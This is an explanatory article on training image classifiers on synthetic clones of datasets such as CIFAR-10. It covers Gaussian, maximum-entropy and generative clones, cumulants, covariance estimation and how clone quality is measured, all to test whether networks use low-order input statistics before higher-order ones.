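# Training neural networks on synthetic clones of a dataset to find which input statistics they use

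## What a cloned dataset is and what it is meant to reveal

Training on dataset clones is a way to find out which statistical properties of its training data a neural network relies on. An experimenter builds an artificial, labelled copy of a dataset, called a clone, which reproduces chosen statistics of the original but need not share the rest. The experimenter trains one copy of a network on the original and another on the clone, then compares how well the two classify real examples. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, applied the method to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They concluded that networks classify using simple statistics, such as averages, early in training and use more complex ones later.

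### What test accuracy leaves open

Image classification means assigning a picture to one of several classes. A network does this by passing the pixel values through layers of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights, which usually start out random. Each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training procedure, takes a small batch of labelled training images, computes how far the network's outputs are from the right labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces this error. Test accuracy is the share of images the network labels correctly in the test set, which contains only images it never trains on. A plot of test accuracy against training steps starts near 10% when there are ten equally common classes.

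A high point on that curve does not show which features of the images the network used. The birds and ships in CIFAR-10 typically have blue backgrounds, as Refinetti and colleagues mention in a footnote, so colour alone carries some information about the label. Many different rules can reach the same accuracy, including poor ones. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review evidence that models often score well on a benchmark by using features that predict the label there but have no causal connection with the task. In one of their examples, language models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models did well on the standard test data with the help of syntactic shortcuts, which failed on sentences chosen to expose them.

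Researchers can look for such features inside the finished network, or they can change the data and watch what happens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, rates controlled manipulation of the training data as the strongest kind of evidence, and adds that cost usually rules it out at realistic scale. Small image datasets make it affordable. Cloning is one such manipulation, and it has four steps:

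1. Choose the statistics of the original that the clone should keep.
2. Sample labelled artificial images from a distribution that has those statistics.
3. Train the same network on the original and on the clone, with the same settings and from the same initial weights.
4. Measure the accuracy of both networks on the test set of the original, again and again as training proceeds.

The test images in step 4 have to be real, since accuracy on artificial images would mostly measure how easy the clone is to classify. While the two curves coincide, the network has gained no accuracy from anything in the original dataset beyond the chosen statistics. The point of divergence is the training step at which the curves separate. Refinetti and colleagues found that this happened after about 50 steps for ResNet18, a convolutional network, when the clone kept only the mean and covariance of each class.

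### Moments and cumulants

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, so its list has 3,072 numbers, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. E[·] denotes the average over a set of images. The mean E[x₁] is the average brightness of one pixel in one colour, and the means of all the numbers over a class form its average image, which is usually a blur. The covariance of two numbers, E[x₁x₂] − E[x₁]E[x₂], is positive if they tend to be high together, as the values of neighbouring pixels do.

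Both are built from moments. A moment is the average of a product of components, and its order is the number of factors, so E[x₁] has order one, E[x₁x₂] order two, and E[x₁x₂x₃] order three. A factor may repeat, so E[x₁⁴] has order four. Some authors subtract the mean from every component first and call the results central moments. The number of moments grows quickly with the order. A CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million distinct second-order moments and about 4.8 billion third-order ones, too many to test the influence of each one separately.

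High-order moments have the drawback that they partly repeat what lower orders already contain. Cumulants remove the repetition. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the covariance. The third is

κ(x₁, x₂, x₃) = E[x₁x₂x₃] − E[x₁]E[x₂x₃] − E[x₂]E[x₁x₃] − E[x₃]E[x₁x₂] + 2E[x₁]E[x₂]E[x₃],

which is the third moment minus everything that means and second moments account for. The general recipe expands the logarithm of E[exp(ξ₁x₁ + ξ₂x₂ + …)] in powers of the ξ's. The coefficients, up to factorials, are the cumulants. Without the logarithm the same expansion gives the moments.

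A single variable is enough to show the difference. Let x follow a Gaussian (the bell-shaped normal distribution) with mean zero and variance σ². Its fourth moment is E[x⁴] = 3σ⁴, which is not zero. All of it follows from the variance, though: four factors fall into two pairs in three ways, and each way contributes σ² × σ². For a variable with mean zero the fourth cumulant subtracts exactly this part,

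κ₄ = E[x⁴] − 3(E[x²])² = 3σ⁴ − 3σ⁴ = 0.

The same cancellation happens at every order above the second. No other distribution with any spread has this property, so "non-Gaussian" and "having higher-order cumulants" mean the same thing.

Suppose the data come from two equally common Gaussian classes, centred at +2 and −2, each with variance 1. Within each class, all cumulants above the second are zero. Over the two classes together, the mean is 0, the second moment is 4 + 1 = 5 and the fourth moment is 16 + 24 + 3 = 43, so the fourth cumulant is 43 − 3 × 25 = −32. With centres at ±a, the fourth cumulant is −2a⁴, which depends on the distance between the class means but not on the variance within the classes. Computing cumulants over the whole dataset would therefore show higher-order structure even though each class is Gaussian.

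The method uses class-wise statistics, meaning means, covariances and higher cumulants computed within one class. A clone with one Gaussian per class, fitted to the mean and covariance of that class, keeps these first two orders and sets all higher cumulants to zero. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, justify using a Gaussian by the principle of maximum entropy. Among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so it adds the least structure beyond those two statistics. The same approach can't produce a clone that matches the data up to order three or four and has zero cumulants beyond, because a distribution with any non-zero cumulant above the second has infinitely many non-zero cumulants. Refinetti and colleagues therefore used generative neural networks for their more faithful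 clones.

A clone should also keep the proportions of the labels. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) presents theory and experiments in which networks first learn how common each label is, regardless of the input. A clone with different class frequencies could give different results from the original for that reason alone. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so its label proportions are easy to match.

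### The distributional simplicity bias

Refinetti and colleagues use clones to test their conjecture of a distributional simplicity bias. It applies to any parametric model, from a single artificial neuron to a deep network, but only if the model learns to classify by SGD. They conjecture that such a model "discriminates its inputs using increasingly higher-order input statistics as training progresses". The conjecture does not specify when statistics of each order begin to matter, or require a network to exhaust the second-order statistics before any third-order ones matter.

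A result from a cloned dataset is also a claim about which statistics a network uses, not which it stores. A network can use the difference between two class means even if neither mean can be recovered from it. Later authors, including Belrose and colleagues, often write that networks "learn" the low-order moments first, which can suggest that the networks store them.

Since 2023, researchers have looked for the bias outside image classification. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) cites several theoretical and experimental results on the bias in classifiers and in models that predict the next token of a text. It adds a result for diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. For about the first 1,000 training steps, a denoising network trained on CIFAR-10 had the same loss on real test images as on samples from a Gaussian with the same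 mean and covariance. Denoising involves no classes, so this result goes beyond the original wording of the bias.

### Simple data and simple functions

According to an older and larger literature, networks learn simple functions first. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this as the tendency of algorithms such as SGD to find solutions that encode "simple functions", and defines simplicity in terms of description length. Another version is spectral bias, in which networks fit the slowly varying, low-frequency parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. These ideas describe the input-output rule that the network has learned, whereas the distributional simplicity bias concerns which properties of the data shaped that rule.

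The complexity of a learned function does not determine the order of the input statistics it depends on. A perceptron, the single-neuron classifier, always separates its classes with a straight line or its flat equivalent in more dimensions. Refinetti and colleagues show that the direction of this line depends first on the class means, then on the covariances as well, and finally on higher-order cumulants, even though the function never becomes more complex. Conversely, a non-linear function may need only low-order statistics. If two Gaussian classes have the same mean but different variances, the best rule assigns values near the mean to the narrow class and values far from it to the wide one. This rule is non-linear but needs only the mean and variances, which are first- and second-order statistics.

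Near its starting point, any smooth model is approximately linear in its weights, a little later approximately quadratic, and so on. This rising degree is why a perceptron learns means, covariances and higher cumulants in turn, but Refinetti and colleagues give two reasons why it cannot fully explain the same sequence in deep networks. First, the approximation fails early in training for networks that learn features, whereas training on a clone sampled from a diffusion model tracks training on the original data for almost the entire run. Second, a model that had reached degree three should respond to any mismatch in third-order cumulants, so the learning curves of networks trained on two different generative clones should separate soon after both diverge from the Gaussian clone's curve. They stay together much longer, which suggests that only some part of each higher cumulant matters at that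 stage. This argument assumes that the third- or fourth-order cumulants of the two clones differ, which is plausible for images from such different generators.

Biderman and colleagues likewise treat the spectral and distributional biases as related, but neither as a straightforward generalisation of the other. They suggest, though nobody has shown, that both might arise because networks favour whatever patterns are disproportionately frequent in the training data, and the patterns that low-order statistics and low frequencies describe well happen to be frequent, either in nature or because of how people collect data.

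A more philosophical objection is that the distinction is only verbal, because any feature of the data that matters for learning can be redescribed as a restriction on the functions the network effectively has available. A referee raised this with the philosophers of science Batterman and Woodward (2025), who argue in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* that networks generalise well to new images largely because images have a particular statistical structure. They cite the clone experiments in support. They replied to the referee, in part, that a preference for smooth functions would not explain success unless images were mostly smooth. The clone experiments add to this answer because the network, training procedure and initial weights are the same in each run, so any difference between the curves must come from the data, however it is described afterwards.

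### The precedent in time-series analysis

Physicists had used the same kind of comparison three decades earlier to answer a different question. *Testing for nonlinearity in time series* (Theiler, Eubank and colleagues, 1992) describes a test for whether an irregular series of measurements, such as sunspot counts or brain waves, contains non-linear structure or is merely correlated noise. The test starts from a null hypothesis, typically that a linear process with Gaussian noise produced the series. It then generates many "surrogate" series that have the same mean, variance and Fourier spectrum as the real one but are otherwise random. The spectrum is equivalent to the correlations between values at different time lags, so the surrogates preserve only the first two orders of statistics, much as a Gaussian clone does.

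To make a surrogate, one takes the Fourier transform of the series, rotates the phase at each frequency by a random angle without changing the amplitude, and transforms back. The angles at frequencies f and −f must be opposite so that the result is real-valued. One then computes a statistic, such as the error of a forecasting method, on the real series and on every surrogate. The gap between the real value and the average surrogate value, divided by the standard deviation of the surrogate values, measures the evidence against the null hypothesis.

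Theiler and colleagues show why the comparison is needed with the Mackey-Glass equation, which produces a series known to be chaotic. When they sampled the series very densely and estimated its dimension, roughly the number of variables needed to describe the motion, the estimate settled at a low value, which could be mistaken for a sign of chaos. The estimate for the surrogates also settled at a low value. Correlation between successive samples produced both results, so the test gave no good evidence even of non-linearity. When they sampled more sparsely and left out pairs of points close together in time, the evidence for non-linearity became overwhelming. They also recommend using surrogates informally, as a "control experiment" for the real data.

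They also envisaged a hierarchy of null hypotheses, from independent noise up to noise with the full set of linear correlations and beyond, and the hierarchy of CIFAR-10 clones has the same structure. But phase randomisation reproduces the spectrum exactly in every surrogate, while a Gaussian clone is a sample from a fitted distribution and matches the original only up to sampling error. Surrogates take little compute, so researchers can make dozens and obtain a proper error bar. Each point of comparison between clones requires a complete training run, and Refinetti and colleagues did three per dataset. Most importantly, a surrogate test checks whether the data contain any structure beyond second order. Photographs are known to contain such structure, and the clone experiment measures when in training a network begins to benefit from it.

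## Making Gaussian clones that match means and covariances

Gaussian clones take the least compute to make because they need only the mean and covariance of each class, not a trained image generator. They can still fail to match these statistics in several ways, some of which affect how to interpret a comparison of learning curves.

### The sampling algorithm

Treat each image as a list x of d numbers, and let a class contain n images. The full-covariance Gaussian clone takes six steps per class:

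1. Average the n images to get the mean μ. Compute the covariance matrix Σ, whose entry for pixels i and j is the sum of (xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ) over all images, divided by n − 1.
2. Find a matrix A such that AAᵀ = Σ, for example by Cholesky factorisation, which gives a triangular A.
3. Draw a list z of d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1.
4. Compute μ + Az.
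5. Replace every negative value by 0 and every value above 255 by 255, the limits of an ordinary image file.
6. Attach the label of the class, and repeat from step 3 until there are enough images.

Step 4 works because a linear combination of Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, and the covariance of Az is AAᵀ, which equals Σ. For two neighbouring pixels, each with mean 120 and standard deviation 65, and a correlation of 0.9 between them, the recipe gives x₁ = 120 + 65z₁ and x₂ = 120 + 58.5z₁ + 28.3z₂. The shared term z₁ makes the pixels rise and fall together. The squares of 58.5 and 28.3 add up to 65², so the second pixel also has the right variance.

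An equivalent method needs no factorisation. It subtracts the mean from each of the n images, multiplies each difference by its own random number from the standard normal distribution, adds up the results, divides by √(n − 1) and adds the mean back. The result has exactly the mean μ and covariance Σ. So before clipping, every image in a full-covariance clone is a random blend of all the real images of its class, some of them with negative weight.

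For the isotropic Gaussian clone, a single number s replaces the matrix A, and each image is μ + sz. The natural choice for s² is the average of the pixel variances, which keeps the total variance of the class. The clone still loses every correlation between pixels, and this makes the classes much easier to tell apart than in the original. If each of 1,024 pixels has independent noise with standard deviation 65, their average has a standard deviation of only 65/32, or about 2. In real photographs, the pixels of one image tend to be bright or dark together. With an average correlation of 0.3 between pixels, the standard deviation of the average would be about 36. A small difference in average brightness between two classes is therefore a much more reliable cue in the isotropic clone than in the original.

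Refinetti and colleagues describe the covariance of their isotropic clone as the identity matrix times the class-wise standard deviation. Taken literally, this would give a class with a standard deviation of 65 a clone with a variance of 65, so the clone's noise would have a standard deviation of only about 8. They probably meant the variance, or multiplied the noise by the standard deviation. Anyone who repeats the experiment should settle this first, because with a noise level of 8 the images would be only slightly grainy copies of the class average.

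*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* makes its clones the same way, with one Gaussian for the whole dataset, fitted to the test images of CIFAR-10 or of CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs. The simpler of its two clones has the identity matrix as its covariance, so every pixel has variance 1 regardless of its variance in the original images. This clone keeps only the mean, whereas an isotropic clone with the average variance also keeps the overall noise level.

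### Correlations between colours

Refinetti and colleagues say in their main text that their full-covariance clone has the correct mean and covariance for each class. In their appendix, they say they sampled from a mixture of ten Gaussians "for each colour channel". If they sampled the red, green and blue parts of an image separately, the clone has the right covariances within each colour but none between colours. Two thirds of the 4.7 million distinct entries in the covariance matrix link different colours.

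The appendix wording fits sampling each colour separately better, and so does their check on images from generative networks, where they plot the covariance error for each colour. Suppose red, green and blue at one pixel have the same variance, and any two have a correlation of 0.9. Sampling them independently would reduce the variance of the pixel's brightness (the average of the three) by 64% and make the variance of the difference between red and green ten times as large. The clone would be full of coloured speckle that real photographs do not have.

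Sampling each colour channel separately would leave out the covariances between colours. The agreement of the two accuracy curves over the first 50 steps or so would then show that neither these covariances nor higher-order cumulants matter yet. But the later divergence could come from the missing covariances, which are second-order statistics, so it would not be evidence that the network had begun to use higher-order cumulants. Belrose and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by joining all three channels into one list before they compute the covariance.

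### Clipping and augmentation

A Gaussian is unbounded, so some sampled pixel values fall outside the valid range of 0 to 255. For a pixel with mean 120 and standard deviation 65, close to the averages over CIFAR-10, about 3.2% of samples fall below 0 and 1.9% above 255. If all 3,072 values in an image had this distribution, about 158 of them would need clipping.

The change in the mean has a simple formula. Let φ and Φ be the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and let L(t) = φ(t) − t(1 − Φ(t)), the average amount by which a standard normal variable exceeds t, counting zero when it does not. A pixel with mean μ and standard deviation σ then has the clipped mean

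μ + σ[L(μ/σ) − L((255 − μ)/σ)].

With the values above, this is 120 + 65 × (0.0127 − 0.0069), or about 120.4. The errors at the two ends nearly cancel in the mean but not in the variance, which falls by 9%, from 4,225 to about 3,850. The covariance of two such pixels also falls by 9 to 10% if they are positively correlated, so the contrast drops but the correlations barely change.

Clipping distorts a pixel's distribution more when its mean is near one end of the range. For a pixel with mean 180 and the same standard deviation, as might occur in the sky behind an aeroplane, 12% of the samples exceed 255. Clipping them lowers the mean to 176 and reduces the variance by 20%. Because clipping makes bright pixels darker and dark ones brighter, it also reduces the differences between class means, which networks are thought to use first.

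Clipping also introduces higher-order cumulants. After clipping, the pixel with mean 120 has an excess kurtosis (the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance) of about −0.57, compared with 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform distribution. An experimenter can correct the mean and variance by starting from a slightly wider, shifted Gaussian, but many samples will still be exactly 0 or 255. At a minimum, the experimenter can recompute the means and covariances of the finished clone and compare them with those of the original dataset.

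Data augmentation has a similar side effect. During training, Refinetti and colleagues pad each image by 4 pixels, crop it at a random position and randomly mirror it. Each combination of crop and orientation is a linear operation, so if the clones and originals have the same mean and covariance before it, they also do afterwards. But the network trains on a mixture of up to 162 Gaussians per class, one for each of 81 crop positions in two orientations, and such a mixture generally has nonzero higher-order cumulants.

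### How many images a covariance matrix needs

A covariance estimated from n images can have non-zero variance in at most n − 1 independent directions. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, enough to cover the 1,024 dimensions of one channel or the 3,072 of all three. CIFAR-100 uses the same image format but has 100 classes with only 500 training images each. The covariance estimate for each channel is therefore singular, with zero variance in at least 525 of the 1,024 directions. The simplest Cholesky routines fail on such a matrix, but a factorisation by eigenvectors or the blending recipe still works.

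The covariance estimate can be inaccurate even when there are more images than dimensions. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, random matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances would range from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))² for large n and d, where n is the number of images and d the number of dimensions. With 5,000 images, the range is 0.30 to 2.1 for one colour channel and 0.05 to 3.2 for all three together.

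The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − ρ)Σ + ρvI,

where I is the identity matrix, v is the average variance and ρ lies between 0 and 1. Shrinkage leaves the eigenvectors as they are and moves every eigenvalue towards v, so the variances that came out too large fall and those that came out too small rise. With any ρ above zero the matrix is no longer singular. As *Large Dimensional Analysis and Optimization of Robust Shrinkage Covariance Matrix Estimators* (2014) sets out the problem, which goes back to Ledoit and Wolf in 2004, one chooses ρ to minimise a distance between the estimate and the true covariance.

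The true covariance is unknown, so the best weight must also be estimated from the data. In *On the Strong Convergence of the Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator*, Bodnar, Gupta and Parolya (2013) derive such weights without assuming a particular distribution. They prove that their estimator attains the smallest squared error of any linear shrinkage estimator as the numbers of variables and samples grow in a fixed ratio. The ratio may be above or below one, so the result covers classes with fewer images than dimensions. Belrose and colleagues use this estimator because their images have nearly as many dimensions as each class has images.

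Whether to shrink the covariance estimate depends on what the clone should match. In a train-on-clone test, the baseline network trains on the same 500 or 5,000 images used to compute the covariance. Those images have exactly the estimated covariance, singular or not, so the unshrunk estimate is a reasonable target. Shrinkage would add noise that the original images lack. With ρ = 0.05 and an average variance of 4,225, this noise has a variance of 211 in every direction, including the fine-grained ones in which photographs hardly vary. In a test-on-clone test, which is how Belrose and colleagues use their clones, the clone stands in for new images, so the covariance of the wider population matters more and the case for shrinkage is stronger.

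It is also unclear how much the small classes in CIFAR-100 matter. Refinetti and colleagues made a Gaussian clone of the dataset, and the deeper networks diverged from the baseline very early. The singular covariance could be a cause only in a limited sense, because the 500 original images of a class span no more directions than their clone does.

The clone is itself a finite sample, so its covariance scatters around the fitted one in the same way. The experimenter can reduce this scatter by making a larger clone, or remove it by adjusting the noise lists z until their sample mean is exactly zero and their sample covariance is exactly the identity matrix. The adjustment requires more images than dimensions, and the match is exact only until the clipping step. Refinetti and colleagues do not give the number of images in their Gaussian clones. The number hardly matters early in training. With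 128 images per batch, the first 50 steps use 6,400 images, and a clone the size of the original lasts 391 steps before any image repeats. Later on, a larger clone would give the network more distinct images than the original does, which would affect the comparison independently of the chosen statistics.

### Why no clone stops at the third order

Refinetti and colleagues cite theorem 7.3.5 in Lukacs's textbook *Characteristic Functions* for the rule that no clone can have non-zero third-order cumulants if all its higher-order cumulants are zero.

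The cases of three and four orders show why it holds. For a single variable x, the cumulants are the coefficients of K(s) = log E[exp(sx)]. If one multiplies the density of x by exp(sx) and rescales it to total 1, the variance of the resulting distribution is the second derivative K″(s). Suppose that the cumulants end at the third. Then

K(s) = κ₁s + κ₂s²/2 + κ₃s³/6 and K″(s) = κ₂ + κ₃s.

Unless κ₃ is zero, this straight line is negative for some values of s, and a variance can't be negative.

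If the cumulants end at the fourth, K″(s) = κ₂ + κ₃s + κ₄s²/2. A negative κ₄ again makes the variance negative when s is large. A positive κ₄ passes that test and fails another. Replacing s by the imaginary number it gives

|E[exp(itx)]| = exp(−κ₂t²/2 + κ₄t⁴/24),

which exceeds 1 when t is large. But exp(itx) always has absolute value 1, so its average cannot have a larger one. The theorem extends the conclusion to every finite order.

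A clone can still match the first three cumulants if it also has nonzero higher-order cumulants, and the experimenter needs a rule for choosing those. Maximum entropy was the rule for the Gaussian clone, but it fails here if pixel values are unbounded. The density would have to be the exponential of a cubic polynomial, and a cubic grows without limit in some direction, so the density's integral would be infinite. Maximum entropy does work if pixel values are limited to a bounded range.

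### Maximum-entropy images within the valid range

Belrose and colleagues therefore look for the highest-entropy distribution that has the chosen statistics and stays within the valid pixel range. The valid images fill a hypercube with one dimension for each number in an image.

If only first-order statistics matter, maximum entropy makes the pixels independent. Independent coordinate sampling fills each pixel with the value of that pixel in a randomly chosen image of the class, choosing a new image for every pixel. The clone keeps the full histogram of each pixel, so it has the right mean and variance everywhere and needs no clipping, but it loses the correlations between pixels. It keeps more than the mean, but only the moments that involve a single pixel, which are 3,072 of the 4.7 million second-order moments in CIFAR-10 and 3,072 of the 4.8 billion third-order ones.

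A second method keeps the mean alone. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the maximum-entropy density for a given mean m is

p(x) = b exp(b − bx) / (exp(b) − 1), with b chosen so that 1/b − 1/(exp(b) − 1) = m.

Belrose and colleagues call this the Conrad distribution and find b numerically. When m is one half, the density is flat. For a pixel with mean 120 on the 0 to 255 scale, b is about 0.35 and the density falls gently from dark to bright. The distribution's standard deviation is about 73, regardless of how much that pixel varies across the photographs.

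For means and covariances within the hypercube, the logarithm of the density is a quadratic function of the pixel values, as it is for a Gaussian. But Belrose and colleagues know of no formula for its coefficients when there is more than one pixel, so they optimise the images directly. They use gradient descent to adjust the pixel values of a set of artificial images until the set has the required mean and covariance, while also raising an estimate of the entropy. This estimate, due to Kozachenko and Leonenko, increases with the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour, so the optimisation spreads the images out as far as the constraints allow.

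Gaussian clones of small images are cheap to make. The largest dataset they imitated was CIFARNet, their own collection of 200,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, in ten classes that roughly match those of CIFAR-10. Generating a full Gaussian clone took about 65 seconds and 29 gigabytes of memory on one Nvidia L40 GPU, at a rental cost of about two cents. But memory and computation grow with the fourth power of the image's side length. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, the same method would need about 150 times as much of each, including more than 4 terabytes of memory.

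Images made this way can look realistic when the originals are simple. Clones of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, are clearly recognisable, while clones of photographed house numbers are less so and clones of CIFAR-10 look nothing like their classes. How much a second-order clone differs from its original therefore depends heavily on the dataset. Belrose and colleagues suggest this is why networks trained on MNIST remain fairly accurate on its clones to the end of training.

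The same optimisation can match third-order statistics too, but this takes much more computation. A CIFARNet image has 12,288 numbers, so the full table of third-order moments has 12,288³ entries and would take up nearly 8 terabytes. Belrose and colleagues therefore compute only one slice of the table at each step, for both the real and the artificial images, and adjust the artificial images to reduce the difference. Running 10,000 steps for each of the ten classes took 36 hours in total on a single Nvidia A40 GPU and cost about $14.50.

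Even with unlimited computing power, a third-order match of this kind could hardly be exact. A CIFARNet class has 20,000 images, so an artificial class of the same size has about 250 million adjustable pixel values. There are only 75 million distinct second-order moments, so the optimisation can find new images that match them. But there are about 300 billion distinct third-order moments, over a thousand times more than the adjustable values. Barring special coincidences, a set of 20,000 images that matched all of them would have to be the original images.

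## Making clones with generative adversarial networks and diffusion models

Making a clone with realistic higher-order statistics usually requires a generative network, which learns from the original images how to turn random noise into new images. The experimenter can't choose which statistics the network reproduces, as they can with a Gaussian clone, whose images come from a formula. The network's samples may match some of CIFAR-10's 4.8 billion third-order moments closely and others badly.

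A generative clone therefore has no definite order. Refinetti and colleagues rank the WGAN clone above the Gaussian one, and CIFAR-5m, a set of images from a diffusion model, above both. They put CIFAR-5m first because its images are sharper and because a ResNet18 trained on it is more accurate on real images. Neither fact shows that its third-order cumulants are closer to those of CIFAR-10 than the WGAN clone's are.

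### One Wasserstein network per class

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks with opposed objectives. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D receives an image and outputs a probability that it is real. Training alternates between changing D to raise

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

and changing G to lower it, where x is a real image. In the ideal case, training ends when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones.

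Refinetti and colleagues trained ten convolutional GANs, one on each class of CIFAR-10, so each generated image takes its label from the network that produced it. With the original training procedure, the images looked appealing but had the wrong covariances, and sometimes the wrong means. Such a clone would have been useless for the experiment, because if its learning curve had departed from the baseline, the cause could have been an error in the means or covariances, which the Gaussian clone is meant to match.

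They switched to the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), which replaces the discriminator with a "critic" f. Training the critic raises

E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))],

under the condition that f changes by at most one unit per unit of distance between two images. The highest value any such f can reach is the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance one would have to move the generated images for their distribution to coincide with the real one. Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, explain that early WGANs enforced the condition by clipping the critic's weights, which could make training unstable. The improved version, which Refinetti and colleagues used, penalises the size of the critic's gradient instead. With this version, the means and covariances of the samples converged towards those of CIFAR-10 as training went on.

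A toy case suggests why the two procedures differ. Suppose every real image is the same uniform grey and every generated image is slightly darker. The Wasserstein distance is the size of the gap between the two greys, so it shrinks as the generated grey approaches the real one. With a perfect discriminator, the original objective has the same value for any gap above zero, so it gives the generator no direction to improve in.

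The Wasserstein distance also limits errors in the moments. The function f(x) = u·x, with u a vector of length one, satisfies the condition on the critic, so the distance between the two mean images can't exceed the Wasserstein distance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a product of two of them has a slope of at most 2, even if both factors are the same pixel, and a product of three has a slope of at most 3. Each second moment is therefore off by at most twice the Wasserstein distance, and each third moment by at most three times. A perfect fit would match moments of every order, and the method doesn't single out the first two. In practice, the critic is a network of limited size and the distance never reaches zero.

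Refinetti and colleagues cite a theoretical result for a much simpler case. *Wasserstein GAN Can Perform PCA* (Cho and Suh, 2019) studies Gaussian data and a linear generator. The best such generator reproduces the principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. The original GAN does not find this solution, while the Wasserstein GAN approaches it as the number of samples grows. The result covers only covariance, and a deep convolutional generator is far from linear, so the evidence for the WGAN clone is the measured convergence of its moments.

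That measurement compares covariances within each colour. A WGAN generates the three colours of an image together, so its samples probably also have roughly the right covariances between colours, which the Gaussian clone may lack. A difference between the two clones' learning curves could then come from these covariances rather than from higher-order statistics.

Training one GAN per class also limits the method to datasets with few classes. Refinetti and colleagues did not have the computing power to train 100 GANs for CIFAR-100, and they left ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, to future work.

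### CIFAR-5m

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, made CIFAR-5m for a different purpose, which was to compare a network that sees the same 50,000 images 100 times with an identical network that sees new images at every step. The second network needs 5 million images, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 for training. They therefore drew 6 million samples from a published denoising diffusion model trained on the CIFAR-10 training set, using 5 million for training and the rest for testing. Such a model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at a time.

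The diffusion model produced images without labels, so Nakkiran and colleagues labelled them with a Big-Transfer model, a large classifier pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, where it was 98.5% accurate. Unlike the WGAN clone, the resulting clone is not guaranteed to have equal numbers of images per class, and its labels depend partly on ImageNet, which is not part of the original dataset.

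CIFAR-5m did not have to match CIFAR-10 closely for their own comparison, because both networks were trained and tested on CIFAR-5m. They found that the two networks had similar test performance, measured by the probability assigned to the correct class, until the one with reused images had almost fitted its training set. Across 500 randomly chosen convolutional architectures, the two results were often within 3 percentage points of each other. This suggests that the number of distinct images in a clone of any kind has little effect on the learning curve until late in training, at least for datasets of around 50,000 images.

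### Training on a clone and classifying a clone

Refinetti and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 to 94% test accuracy and used it to check the WGAN clone. The ResNet18 assigned 80% of the WGAN images to the intended class. For CIFAR-5m, they cite 95% and 89% from Nakkiran and colleagues, and conclude that CIFAR-5m is the more accurate approximation "by this measure".

The cited figures belong to a different measure, though. Both are accuracies on the real CIFAR-10 test set, and they come from two separately trained networks. The ResNet18 that reached 95% had trained on CIFAR-10, and the one that reached 89% had trained on 50,000 images from CIFAR-5m. In the WGAN check, a single network trained on real images and then classified the clone. Nakkiran and colleagues also ran that test on CIFAR-5m, and their error rates convert to these accuracies:

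| Network | Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-5m |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 90.4% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-5m | 89.0% | 89.4% |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 96.8% | 90.9% |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-5m | 91.2% | 90.3% |

The WGAN clone's 80% should therefore be compared with 90.4% for CIFAR-5m. A ResNet18 loses about 14 percentage points going from real images to the WGAN clone, and 4.6 going from real images to CIFAR-5m. CIFAR-5m still ranks above the WGAN clone after this correction, which is consistent with the higher final accuracy of networks trained on CIFAR-5m.

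Even this comparison is not quite fair, because the two clones get their labels in different ways. Every image from the WGAN trained on cats is labelled "cat", even a shapeless blob, and a classifier will often disagree with that label. Big-Transfer gives each of the diffusion model's images whatever class seems most likely, so a ResNet18 trained on the same photographs may well assign a blob the same class. Some of CIFAR-5m's 10-point advantage could therefore come from agreement between the two classifiers rather than from better images.

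Shmelkov and colleagues had already separated the two measurements, which they call GAN-train and GAN-test. GAN-train is the accuracy of a classifier trained on generated images and tested on real ones, and GAN-test is the accuracy of a classifier trained on real images and tested on generated ones. GAN-test measures how recognisable the generated images are, while GAN-train also depends on how varied they are. For example, a generator that produced the same convincing horse every time would get a perfect GAN-test score for horses, but a classifier trained on its output would recognise few other horses. The 80% figure is a GAN-test score, so we can infer little from it about variety, which matters a great deal when the clone is used as training data.

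### The classification accuracy score

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, applied GAN-train to large generators, under the name in their title. They replaced every image in the ImageNet training set with a generated image of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 and tested it on real photographs. At 256 × 256 pixels, its accuracy was 73.1% after training on the original. With images from BigGAN-deep, then a leading GAN, it was 42.7%, and with images from VQ-VAE-2, a model of a different type, 54.8%. (Their abstract gives the losses for BigGAN-deep as 27.9% for a single guess and 41.6% for five guesses. These are relative losses, and the table of results shows that the two are the wrong way round.)

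On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-56 reached 92.6% accuracy after training on the original images, and at best 76.4% after training on generated ones. This 16-point loss is much larger than the 6 points a ResNet18 lost with CIFAR-5m a year later. The networks and training recipes differ, but diffusion samples were clearly much better training data than most earlier generated images.

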